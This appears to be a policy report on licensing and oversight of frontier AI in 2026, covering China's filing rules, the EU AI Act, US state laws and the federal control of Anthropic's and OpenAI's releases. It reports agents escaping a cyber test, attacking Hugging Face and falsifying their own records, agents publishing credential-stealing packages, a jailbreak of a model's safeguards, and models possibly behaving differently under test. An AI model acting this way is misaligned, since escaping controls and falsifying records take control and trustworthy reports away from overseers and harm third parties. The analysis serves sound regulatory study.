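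Regulating companies could still involve licensing. The duties could range from publishing safety information to the licenses and constant inspections used for nuclear power, and Ball and Ramakrishnan don't choose between them. If the law required permission for particular releases, the agency would still need to know what to test and when to refuse, and the proposal addresses refusals less well than it addresses whom to regulate.

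### The predictions by late 2026

The critics were right that training computation would become a poor guide to capability. They mostly expected falling costs to cause this, but reasoning models weakened the connection within about a year of the Blumenthal-Hawley outline. Supporters of licensing were right that frontier development would remain expensive, and in 2025 Ball and Ramakrishnan still counted only five to ten American companies at the frontier. These predictions are compatible because an old capability can become cheap while the newest one remains expensive.

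Anderljung and colleagues' concern about models used inside companies has also held up. In its 2025 and 2026 risk reports, Anthropic examined whether its own models might sabotage the company's work, a danger that a license to sell would not have covered.

*Certified Safe* assumed that developers would release a new generation every one or two years, which would leave time for a long review of each. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 and had reached Opus 4.6 by February 2026. An agency would have had to treat most of those versions as updates or work much faster than the FAA.

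The prediction that a federal license would entrench large companies is untested because Congress hasn't created one. The Trump administration withdrew earlier safety requirements and, in June 2026, set up a voluntary system for companies to share models with federal evaluators. The president had rejected a more ambitious draft, according to the Hoover Institution. The final order states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or clearance before release.

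## Registration and notice in force: China, the European Union and US states

China, the European Union and three US states have passed rules for developers of advanced AI. Only China makes companies wait for an official decision, under a procedure it calls filing. The EU requires developers to notify it of their most powerful models. California, New York and Illinois require developers to publish safety plans and report certain incidents.

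### China's two filings

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which regulates the internet, and three other agencies introduced the first filing requirement in December 2021. *Artificial Intelligence*, a timeline by the German research institute MERICS, attributes the rule to concern about how algorithms spread content and make decisions. A company whose video recommendations could influence public opinion, for example, must file a description of its algorithm within ten working days of launching the service. This is registration in the strict sense, because the company can launch before it files.

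In 2023 the CAC added a separate filing for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. Yin, Deng and colleagues (*Cybersecurity 2026*) call the result "dual filing". A public chatbot needs both filings, but a product that only recommends or ranks items needs only the earlier one.

The second filing applies to public services that could shape opinion or mobilize people. Officials interpret that description broadly. Seven services that completed the filing in July 2026 run on phones, including Apple Intelligence and Samsung's Galaxy AI, according to a bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree. A company that trains a model and uses it only internally doesn't need to file. If a company builds an application on a model that someone else has filed, it registers with the local CAC office instead and must tell users which model the application runs on.

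The number of filed services grew from 64 in December 2023 to 302 a year later (Cui, 2025) and 748 at the end of 2025 (MLex, *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025*, 2026). By October 31, 2026, companies had filed 1,245 services and registered another 955 applications (Cyberspace Administration of China, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）*, 2026).

### A filing that works as a license

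China's generative AI filing is in practice a license, although the Chinese word for filing, *bei'an*, means putting something on record. A company has to complete the filing before it launches a covered service, and officials can ask for changes or decline to accept it.

The waiting time also suggests that officials do more than record a notice. In February 2026, Beijing's internet office announced that it had cut the average filing time to two months by guiding companies one on one, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Companies had filed 216 models there by then. This guidance might help companies fix their models, or it might just help them write filings that officials will accept.

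Apple launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, about 21 months before it completed the Chinese filing for phones, though the filing may not explain the whole gap. That filing evidently didn't cover Apple's other devices, because the company completed filing for tablets and laptops only in November 2026, according to a headline that accompanies Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

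The CAC's totals count completed filings, not refusals or withdrawn applications. Without those, outsiders can't tell how selective the process is.

### What a company has to test

A company submits a safety assessment with its generative AI filing. TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, gave the first detailed instructions in *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), or TC260-003. The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China followed with a national standard, *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on November 1, 2025. Baidu and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei helped draft both documents. Companies commonly help draft technical standards, so their involvement doesn't by itself show regulatory capture.

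The assessment begins with the training data. Before collecting data from a source, such as a website, the company checks a random sample. If more than 5% of the sample contains "illegal and unhealthy" information, the company can't use that source. It repeats the check after collecting the data, then filters everything and takes further samples to see what the filters missed.

Next the company tests the model by writing at least 2,000 questions covering 31 listed risks and checking its answers to at least 1,000 of them. The company also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and another 500 that it should answer.

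| What the company checks | Smallest sample | Required result |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, by hand | 4,000 items | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, with software | 10% of the data | At least 98% acceptable |
| Model's answers | 1,000 questions | At least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | Refuses at least 95% |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | Refuses at most 5% |

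Without the last test, a model could pass by refusing to discuss anything sensitive. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects. The company must update all its question banks at least once a month.

Both documents use these figures, but the 2025 standard applies the training-data checks separately to text, images, audio and video. It also puts the testing methods and most of the pass rates in an appendix marked "for reference". The 5% limit on data sources and the 90% pass rate for answers remain in the main text.

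The company can carry out the assessment itself. Under TC260's 2024 instructions, its legal representative and the managers responsible for safety and for legal compliance had to sign the report. A company that missed a requirement could submit its report if it explained why, and either proved that another measure worked equally well or described how it would comply later. The CAC therefore had some discretion over such companies.

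### Passing on average

Seventeen of the 31 risks concern discrimination or prohibited content, political or otherwise. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, promoting terrorism, and discriminating by sex or region. Twelve more cover commercial violations and harm to other people's rights, such as copyright infringement and defamation. The last two are inaccurate and useless answers in sensitive services such as medicine.

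For this kind of content, the filing probably gives the government substantive control. Companies have to discard data and retrain models to meet the standard, and they can't legally offer a failing model to the Chinese public. But the required pass rates are averages over many different risks, so a model can pass while failing completely on one of them.

Suppose a company writes 2,000 questions, of which 50, the minimum, are about terrorism and extremism. A random sample of 1,000 would include about 25 of those. A model that answered all 25 unacceptably and the rest acceptably would score 97.5%, above the required 90%. The refusal test has the same weakness. If 20 of the 500 questions that the model should refuse concern terrorism, about 12 will appear in a sample of 300. A model that answered all 12 but refused the rest would still have a refusal rate of 96%. An official who looked at the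 results for each risk might well object, but the model would have met both targets.

The company also writes its own questions, so it has an incentive to make them easy. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again, which is a sensible way to repair known faults. But if the company used similar questions in its official assessment, a good score would be weak evidence of how the model handles unfamiliar ones.

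The tests leave out most of the dangers that led people to propose licensing frontier models. TC260's 2024 document told companies to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. It included no test for any of these abilities, and the main text of the 2025 standard omits the warning. A question about making a nerve agent could fit under terrorism or harm to health, but testing whether a model refuses to answer would not measure how much it could help someone who got around the refusal.

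That difference matters especially for models whose weights anyone can download, because users can retrain them to stop refusing requests. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a downloadable model with 2.8 trillion parameters, or adjustable numbers. A filing can control the version of such a model that a company offers as a service in China, but not what users elsewhere do with their copies.

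After an important update, the company has to reassess the model internally. The standard doesn't define "important", so the company has some freedom to decide when to test again.

New Chinese rules may cover other risks. In July 2026 the national standards agency approved work on a mandatory safety standard for AI agents, which can take actions as well as answer questions, according to the trade weekly 网信产业动态周报. In October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of those technologies in advance, as ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). This registration applies only to exports, so it doesn't fill the gap in the domestic tests.

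### Finding the companies that don't file

In April 2026 the CAC began a campaign against AI products that broke its rules. Its targets included services that had failed to file or register, weak content filters, poisoned training data and missing labels on AI-generated material. By early July officials had taken action against more than 14,000 websites, apps, agents and other AI products, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

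That is more than six times the 2,200 services and applications that had completed filing or registration by the end of October. This suggests that many products operate outside the system, although some of the 14,000 could have been filed services that broke other rules. Xinhua doesn't report how many lacked a filing or what happened to them. Beijing's office removed some apps, and Huawei began checking for filings in its app store. If an app store requires proof of filing, officials don't have to find every small developer themselves.

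It is harder to know how strictly officials check the assessments of companies that do file. In the introduction to the English translation of the 2025 standard, the editor doubts that China can enforce its stricter requirements while its AI companies compete so fiercely and release new models so quickly. Officials could discover a false report by taking a random sample of a company's training data, but probably not by reading only the signed summary.

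### Notifying the European Commission

Under the EU AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission about any general-purpose model with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. As training becomes more efficient, this threshold will cover less capable models. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk.

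The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission after the model meets the condition, or after the developer learns that it will. Developers usually plan how much computation a large training run will use, so they can give notice before training ends. A developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The requirement is a form of registration because the developer doesn't need the Commission's consent to keep training or release the model.

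A developer that has to notify the Commission must also test the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. It can show that it complies by following the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drew up with companies and other groups. Companies that sign the safety chapter promise to write a framework for managing risks and to give the Commission a report on each model, normally by the time they release it. The report is somewhat like a safety case, because it must explain why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable, but the company doesn't have to wait for anyone to accept it before releasing the model.

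These duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand documents, examine a model, require changes, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one, though a recall wouldn't affect copies that people had already downloaded. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

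By December 2026 the Commission had held these powers for only four months. The incidents involving OpenAI's agents that year show more about what the Commission can learn than about how it will use its powers.

### Did anyone have to report the agents?

In July 2026, during a test of how well OpenAI's models could carry out cyberattacks, the models escaped from the test environment and broke into part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, and about 700 took part in the attack. They got around barriers meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another, and some falsified the records of what they had done. OpenAI reported the incident to the public and to the Commission's AI Office.

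OpenAI may not have had a legal duty to tell the Commission. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the law defines a serious incident as one that results in death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, violation of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits the Hugging Face attack, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. On a literal reading, an AI system could break into another company's computers without causing a serious incident.

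The problem arose because legislators defined serious incidents for AI systems with a particular use, such as a medical device, and kept that definition when they added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. The Commission's guidelines and the Code of Practice, which OpenAI has signed, are meant to fix this by also counting serious cybersecurity breaches. The Code gives companies five days to report such a breach. Neither document binds the courts, though only the Commission enforces this part of the law.

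Even the phrase "cybersecurity breach" is somewhat unclear, because it could mean only an attack on the model. LawAI argues that it also covers attacks by the model, since one of the Commission's examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment. This reading is sensible because the duty is meant to tell regulators about dangerous behavior, and an attack by a model is at least as relevant to that as an attack on one.

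It is also unclear which models the law covers. The AI Act applies most clearly to models on the EU market, and the main attacker was an internal OpenAI model that the company didn't intend to release. But agents running GPT-5.6 Sol also took part, and OpenAI released that model on July 9, while the incident was under way. LawAI thinks Sol's involvement brought the incident under the law, and that the report then had to cover every model that played a significant part. If only the internal model had taken part, OpenAI would have had a much better argument for not reporting the incident.

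OpenAI didn't report an earlier incident to the AI Office. In May its agents had flooded RubyGems, a public library of software for programmers, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI hasn't said whether it reported a June breach of an Australian government health portal. The reporting duty is so uncertain that these omissions don't prove OpenAI broke the law, but they show that the Commission can have a model on its register and still not be told when that model, or a more capable one from the same company, has attacked somebody.

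LawAI recommends clearer definitions and wants companies to report near misses that reveal a higher risk. It also suggests shielding companies from penalties when they report, as some aviation reporting systems do. This protection would have to be limited, since regulators still need to act against a company that repeatedly reports the same failure without fixing it.

### California, New York and Illinois

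According to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, the three state laws center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None requires permission to train or release a model. Some proposals in Congress would override these laws.

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report on each new frontier model at release. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, far less than the largest European fine.

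AEI considers mandatory transparency the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. This is the usual argument for management duties. Their usual weakness is that the developer chooses what to promise, so a company with a vague framework has less to violate than one that makes precise commitments.

California also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to its Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. But LawAI points out that three of the law's four categories apply only after physical or very large financial harm. Developers have to report stolen model weights or a loss of control only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The third category, harm from a catastrophic risk, requires at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, but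 only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The Hugging Face attack would probably fall outside the first three categories. The falsified records might bring it under the fourth, but OpenAI would have to decide whether the chance of a catastrophe had materially increased. A developer would not have to report a foreign government's theft of its model weights unless someone was hurt, and by then warning other developers would be much less useful.

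When an incident qualifies, the developer has to give the date, the reason it qualifies, whether it involved internal use, and a "short and plain" description. SB 53 doesn't give the emergency office the power to order a technical investigation or a follow-up report, or to warn other developers whose models might fail in the same way. US nuclear regulators had a similar problem after the 1977 valve failure at Davis-Besse, when nobody passed the lesson on to the operators at Three Mile Island.

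Large developers also send the office quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used internally. This gives California information about models that customers cannot buy. But developers decide which assessments to carry out, so they can limit what the state learns by assessing their models less carefully.

A 2026 executive order directed California officials to recommend changes, including a new definition of reportable incidents that covers loss of control. LawAI proposes requiring reports of autonomous cyberattacks and escapes from control, whether or not they cause harm. Developers would also need reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, and investigators could demand records and testimony and examine the systems with outside experts.

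New York's law similarly combines public frameworks with incident reports. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, but it doesn't take effect until January 2027. Illinois's law, which the governor signed on July 6, 2026, adds a yearly audit by an independent third party, according to the Merits & Tree bulletin. An auditor could discover that a company hadn't followed its framework, which officials might never learn from the published document.

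### What each authority can learn and stop

| | What the authority learns | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| China | Results of tests on training data and answers, for services offered to the public | A public service before launch, by declining the filing, or afterwards |
| European Union | Which models exceed the threshold, how developers assess their risks, and some incidents | A model on the EU market, by ordering its restriction, withdrawal or recall |
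| California | Public frameworks and model reports, summaries of internal risks, and a few kinds of incident | No release; the attorney general can sue for violations |
| New York | Public frameworks and incident reports | No release |
| Illinois | Similar information, plus a yearly independent audit | No release |

China has the strongest power to stop a launch, but it mostly tests the content of a model's outputs. The European Commission can ask for much better evidence about dangerous abilities, but only the developer has to judge whether that evidence is good enough before release. California's officials receive some information about developers' internal use of their models but have little power to act on it.

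Suppose a developer discovers that its new model is very good at breaking into computer networks and decides to use it only inside the company. In China it would have nothing to file, because the filing requirement covers public services. In the EU it might have to notify the Commission if it planned to sell the model there later, but it is less clear whether the law would apply if it never did. In California, a large developer that had assessed the danger would have to include it in its next quarterly summary. The state's emergency office could read the summary but could not order the company to stop using the model.

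## US government control over model releases in 2026

No US law requires a company to get permission before it releases an AI model. But in June 2026 the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Both actions came within four weeks of an executive order in which President Trump disclaimed any licensing requirement.

### Executive Order 14409

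In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The White House drafted an order on such models and invited technology executives to a signing ceremony. It canceled the ceremony a few hours beforehand, reportedly because of phone calls from David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, and other technology leaders (Tillipman, 2026, *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*). One worry was that a voluntary review would become a license requirement. The version Trump signed on June 2 gave the government 30 days with a new model instead of 90.

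Most of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), concerns cybersecurity. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which conducts electronic spying and protects military networks, decides which models count as "covered frontier models" based on a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities. A developer may ask whether its model is covered, give the government access to it, and help choose "trusted partners" that will get it early, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The 30 days come before the release to those partners, so the public could wait longer.

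A capability benchmark measures the hazard more directly than a compute threshold does. But this one covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that was much better at biology than at hacking could fall outside it. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists other possible gaps: developers may decline to take part, 30 days may be too short to find the risks, and the order came with no new funding.

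The disclaimer limits only what officials can do under one section of the order. It provides that nothing "in this section" authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for AI models. A later clause leaves every agency's existing legal powers untouched, and ten days later the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

### Nineteen days without Fable

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and went to the general public, while Mythos had fewer and went to a small group of organizations that used it for cyberdefense.

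On June 12, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. The letter cited national security but gave no details, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent it, Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

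The government had learned that Amazon researchers could jailbreak Fable, or get around some of its safeguards. Officials phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who tried to explain why he saw no need to shut the model down. The officials later complained that he hadn't taken the problem seriously enough, according to *AI #173* on commentator Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, thezvi.

On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos for some US organizations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. It lifted the controls on both models on June 30, and Fable returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent two weeks working with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reported.

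In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic committed to giving the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, reporting serious jailbreaks quickly, providing staff and computing power for joint research, and helping develop a voluntary industry standard. Some of this continued work Anthropic was already doing. Other developers couldn't tell from the list which commitments, if any, had persuaded the government to lift the controls.

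### A weak finding and a real change

With the jailbreak, Fable had identified several software vulnerabilities and written code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable ones, including its own Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit code. If Anthropic's tests were sound, attackers could still get the same help from other models after Fable was withdrawn.

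Anthropic was defending its own product, so an independent comparison would be more credible. There is also a reasonable case for caution apart from these particular vulnerabilities. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from using the abilities of Mythos, and somebody had got past one of them within three days of the launch. An official who couldn't tell how serious that was might well want the model offline while somebody checked. But by the evening of June 12, Anthropic had already found that other public models could discover the flaws it had been shown. A competent reviewer could probably have repeated that comparison in a few days, while Fable was offline for 19 days.

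The government also had no agreed way to judge how bad a jailbreak is. Anthropic has since begun drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. Its proposal scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do
- how many different kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

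Amazon's discovery would score low on the first measure. A widely known trick that unlocked many kinds of advanced attack on the first try would score high on all four. Officials could use a scale like this to decide in advance what score justifies withdrawing a model, though they would be unwise to let the companies alone choose that score.

Fable did change as a result of the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also stops more harmless requests during ordinary programming. As an invented example, suppose 10 of every million requests are harmful, and a stricter filter catches 99% of them instead of 90% but blocks 1% of harmless requests instead of 0.5%. Per million requests, it would stop about one more harmful request and about 5,000 more harmless ones. That could still be a good trade if the one harmful request would have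 led to a serious attack.

The tradeoff looks poor in this case. When the filter blocks a request to Fable, Opus 4.8 answers instead, and it is one of the models that could find the same vulnerabilities. The government exercised substantive control, but the public evidence suggests the change made little difference to the risk.

### Which experts took part

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor had already been testing models under agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024. Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. By then, CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models. CAISI is part of the federal standards agency, and the agreements were public.

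The June order gave the decisive judgment to the NSA instead. A week later, officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they put the order into effect, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Tillipman cites. Mowshowitz's blog post *The Once And Future Fable #5* quotes Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, as saying that CAISI was under a stop-work order for most of the Fable episode.

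Anthropic, however, reports that CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. Both accounts could be true if officials brought CAISI in late. If the researchers did consider the old safeguards that strong, officials would have benefited from consulting them before June 12.

In the weeks before the launch, Anthropic had also tested Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total with the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organizations. None of the testers found a universal jailbreak, one that gives access to a wide range of dangerous abilities. Under a licensing regime, a developer that passed such tests would have a document stating what it could sell and under what conditions. Anthropic, however, had no assurance about how the government would respond to the first narrow jailbreak, which it had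 publicly said was bound to come.

Fable's return also depended on approval from the NSA and the Pentagon, according to an Axios report that Mowshowitz describes. The Pentagon had been fighting Anthropic since February over the terms for using the company's models, and was defending in court its designation of Anthropic as a "supply chain risk". One of the reviewers was therefore also the applicant's opponent in a lawsuit, though this doesn't show that the dispute influenced the decision.

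### OpenAI asks first

OpenAI had planned to release its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on June 26. It showed them to the government beforehand and, at the government's request, began with what its announcement called "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". About 20 organizations got access. According to the law firm Steptoe, the White House had approved each one, the list was not public, and nobody could apply to join it.

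Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, in contrast to what had happened to Anthropic. The company also said this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default. Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) quotes a post in which OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the delay "bad news." On July 8, Axios reported that the administration had cleared OpenAI to release the models, and the company did so the next day.

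| 2026 | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Public | A few cyberdefense partners | Not released |
| June 12 | Nobody | Nobody | Not released |
| June 26 | Nobody | More than 100 US institutions | About 20 approved organizations |
| July 1 | Public | Approved organizations | About 20 approved organizations |
| July 9 | Public | Approved organizations | Public |

The executive order would not have made it illegal for OpenAI to launch on June 26, so this wasn't a license in the strict sense. But the company waited for an official decision and launched when it got one.

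The review concerned a release to customers, so even a strict review might not have covered the internal model that was the main attacker in the Hugging Face incident that July.

### The unpublished framework

The June order gave officials until August 1 to work out the details of the voluntary review. On August 3 the White House said it had finished the framework on time but would not release it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Officials invited other companies to a meeting the next day to go over the final version. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, sent staff to the meeting.

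The order classifies the benchmark and the threshold for a covered model, but not the framework itself. An official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone." Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House had no plans to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details.

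Critics who usually disagree about regulation have objected to the secrecy. According to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026), a coalition of groups from the left and the right has asked the White House to publish the framework. Londoño (2026), of the libertarian Cato Institute, also objected. Stan reports that officials had largely left out the developers of open-source models. Leaving them out favors large companies more directly than compliance costs do, because a small developer can't find out what it would have to comply with.

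CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* that the framework was still secret on September 10. On October 13, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* which models the framework covered, who could read it, and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

Without the framework, the releases that followed are hard to interpret. If a new model came out on schedule in the autumn, the NSA may have examined and cleared it, found it too weak to be covered, or never received it. A delay would be just as ambiguous, because companies often postpone models for their own reasons. Outsiders depend on what the developer or the government discloses about each release, and they have no published rule to check those disclosures against.

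### How a voluntary scheme can bind

OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic two weeks before its own launch. Conner calls the export controls an implicit threat to every future frontier model, which could explain why a company would agree to wait even if nobody mentioned them.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a new model will earn $25 million a day until a competitor overtakes it in 120 days, or $3 billion in total. If the company waits 30 days, it loses $750 million. If it refuses and the government bans the model for all 120 days, it loses the full $3 billion. Waiting is cheaper on average if the company thinks the chance of a ban is above 25%. Waiting would cost less if the company used the 30 days for testing it had to do anyway.

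If there were a published standard, the company could reduce the chance of a ban by making its model safer. Without one, it may do better by staying on good terms with the officials who decide. Making the model safer might also help with that, but the scheme doesn't ensure that it will.

The government is also a large customer, and Tillipman, who specializes in government contracts, expects its role as a buyer to matter more in the long run. An agency buying AI could rate suppliers higher if they took part in the voluntary review, and later refuse to consider any that hadn't. Agencies generally can't test a frontier model's hacking ability themselves, so they would have good reason to rely on a central review even if nobody told them to.

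Guidance to federal agencies has become a requirement for companies before. FedRAMP, the federal system for checking the security of cloud services, began as guidance on how agencies should authorize them. It became a practical requirement for selling to the government, and Congress later wrote it into law. Procurement requirements can also reach companies that never deal with the government. The Department of Energy has a clause on "unbiased AI" that contractors must impose on their subcontractors at every level, so a developer could be bound by it because one of the developer's customers has a contract with the agency.

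Officials can also end contracts. A presidential memorandum signed three days after the executive order directs defense and intelligence agencies, where the law allows, to drop companies that show a pattern of conduct inconsistent with its AI policies. The government had already ordered every agency to stop using Anthropic's technology during the dispute with the company. A court temporarily blocked that order and the supply chain designation, but by then other developers had seen how much business a disagreement with the government could cost them.

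### Export law and its limits

The Commerce Department's power over exports comes mainly from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department can require companies to get a license before exporting a sensitive technology. Under a long-standing rule, sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. The department can impose the license requirement on a single company by letter, without first publishing a rule, as it did in 2022 when it restricted Nvidia's sales of advanced chips to China. The letter to Anthropic seems to have worked in much the same way.

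The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the order as an escalation in the use of export controls. Conner thinks it starkly contradicted the disclaimer Trump had signed ten days earlier. The order went against the spirit of the disclaimer, but the wording did not prohibit it.

Export law is an awkward tool for controlling releases because it depends mainly on who receives a technology rather than how safe it is. The June order formally left Americans free to use Fable, and they lost access only because Anthropic couldn't tell them apart from foreign users. Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need ways to check users' nationality. A developer that could do so could obey the same order and keep selling to Americans, including criminals.

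It is also debatable whether answering a foreign user's question counts as exporting a model, because the weights stay in the data center and the user receives only text. Export rules generally don't cover technology that is already public, so they would be little use once a developer published a model's weights.

A company would struggle to challenge an export order in court. The 2018 law exempts these orders from the usual procedures for reviewing agency decisions, so the company would mostly have to argue that officials had exceeded their powers or violated the Constitution. Ball thinks the most important legal questions about AI now concern the First Amendment, and wants lawyers to look for cases that would establish that creating and using frontier models is protected expression.

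Mowshowitz doubts that such a victory would have the intended effect. He expects that if courts prevented the government from controlling what people did with a finished model, the government would instead try to stop companies from training dangerous models.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is another possible source of authority. It lets the president require companies to fill government orders first and to provide information about their industry. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on it to make developers report very large training runs, but Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. The act is a fairly natural basis for requiring reports, but using it to ban the release of a model would be much harder to justify.

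### Who should be able to stop a release?

The administration's security concerns are real, and several of its critics accept them. Anthropic says Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. The system of trusted partners is meant to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get a similar tool. Mowshowitz points out that if both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers can do a lot of damage before defenders finish patching.

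Ball objects that companies can't meet requirements that don't exist. In *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026), published on the day of OpenAI's limited preview, he argued that the June order created an involuntary licensing regime and that nobody knew how to qualify. He thought even the administration didn't know what precautions would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos, and he expected it to refuse by default until it knew.

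He also thinks delay is unusually expensive in this industry. In a passage that Willison (2026) reproduces, he writes that developers recover much of the cost of a frontier model in its first few months, before competitors catch up. Companies are also building data centers on the assumption that they can sell to the whole world, and sales to 100 approved American customers wouldn't cover the cost.

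Ball has argued since 2025 for regulating companies instead of individual models, and his essay again proposes starting with developers' own safety frameworks and having private auditors check them. He has announced that he is joining OpenAI to build a frontier AI policy team, according to Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so his interests now overlap with the industry's. That is a reason to check his estimate of the cost of delay against someone else's, but the lack of criteria is documented.

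Conner is more worried about abuse, and gives hypothetical examples. Officials could secretly give one political party's national committee early access to a powerful model before an election and deny it to the other. They could hold up one company's model and approve a model from a competitor, perhaps one in which the president's family had invested. Such favoritism is easy to hide in a scheme with no published criteria or list of decisions.

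Even so, Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Conner thinks Congress may need to give the president a clear power to restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override. Anthropic also wants the government to have the power to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and some bills in Congress would create such a power. In December, Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) called for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release, "under the rule of law."

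An independent agency is the traditional protection against favoritism, but the Supreme Court made one much harder to create in June 2026. It ruled 6–3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of regulatory agencies at will, with an exception for the Federal Reserve. A president could therefore fire members of a future AI licensing commission for refusing to approve a favored company's model. Preventing favoritism would depend more on published criteria and court review.

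Some secrecy would still be necessary. If developers knew the questions in the NSA's benchmark, they could train their models to get a particular score, and a description of the attacks it simulates might help real attackers. Tillipman accepts this but thinks the government could keep the test questions and threat information classified while publishing the method and explaining what a designation means. She would have CAISI run the public part and approve outside testers, with the NSA supplying the classified part. A developer could then find out what standard it had to meet, and a court could check whether officials had held its competitors to the same one.

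## What an examiner can find out about a frontier model in 2026

Even a published standard is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model meets it. An examiner now has roughly five kinds of evidence, and each is more useful for finding a danger than for ruling one out.

| Evidence | What a bad result proves | What a good result proves |
|---|---|---|
| Capability evaluation | The model can do the dangerous task under test conditions | These testers couldn't get it to, with the time and methods they had |
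| Trial with human users | The model makes people like the participants better at the task | Any help was too small for a trial of that size to detect |
| Behavior test | The model misbehaves in at least one situation | It behaved in the situations tested, perhaps because it recognized them as tests |
| Inspection of internal workings | Something inside the model points to a specific problem | Inspectors saw no problem in the parts they can interpret |
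| Records of internal use | The behavior has happened in real work | The company's monitors didn't record any |

### Eleven hours or 270

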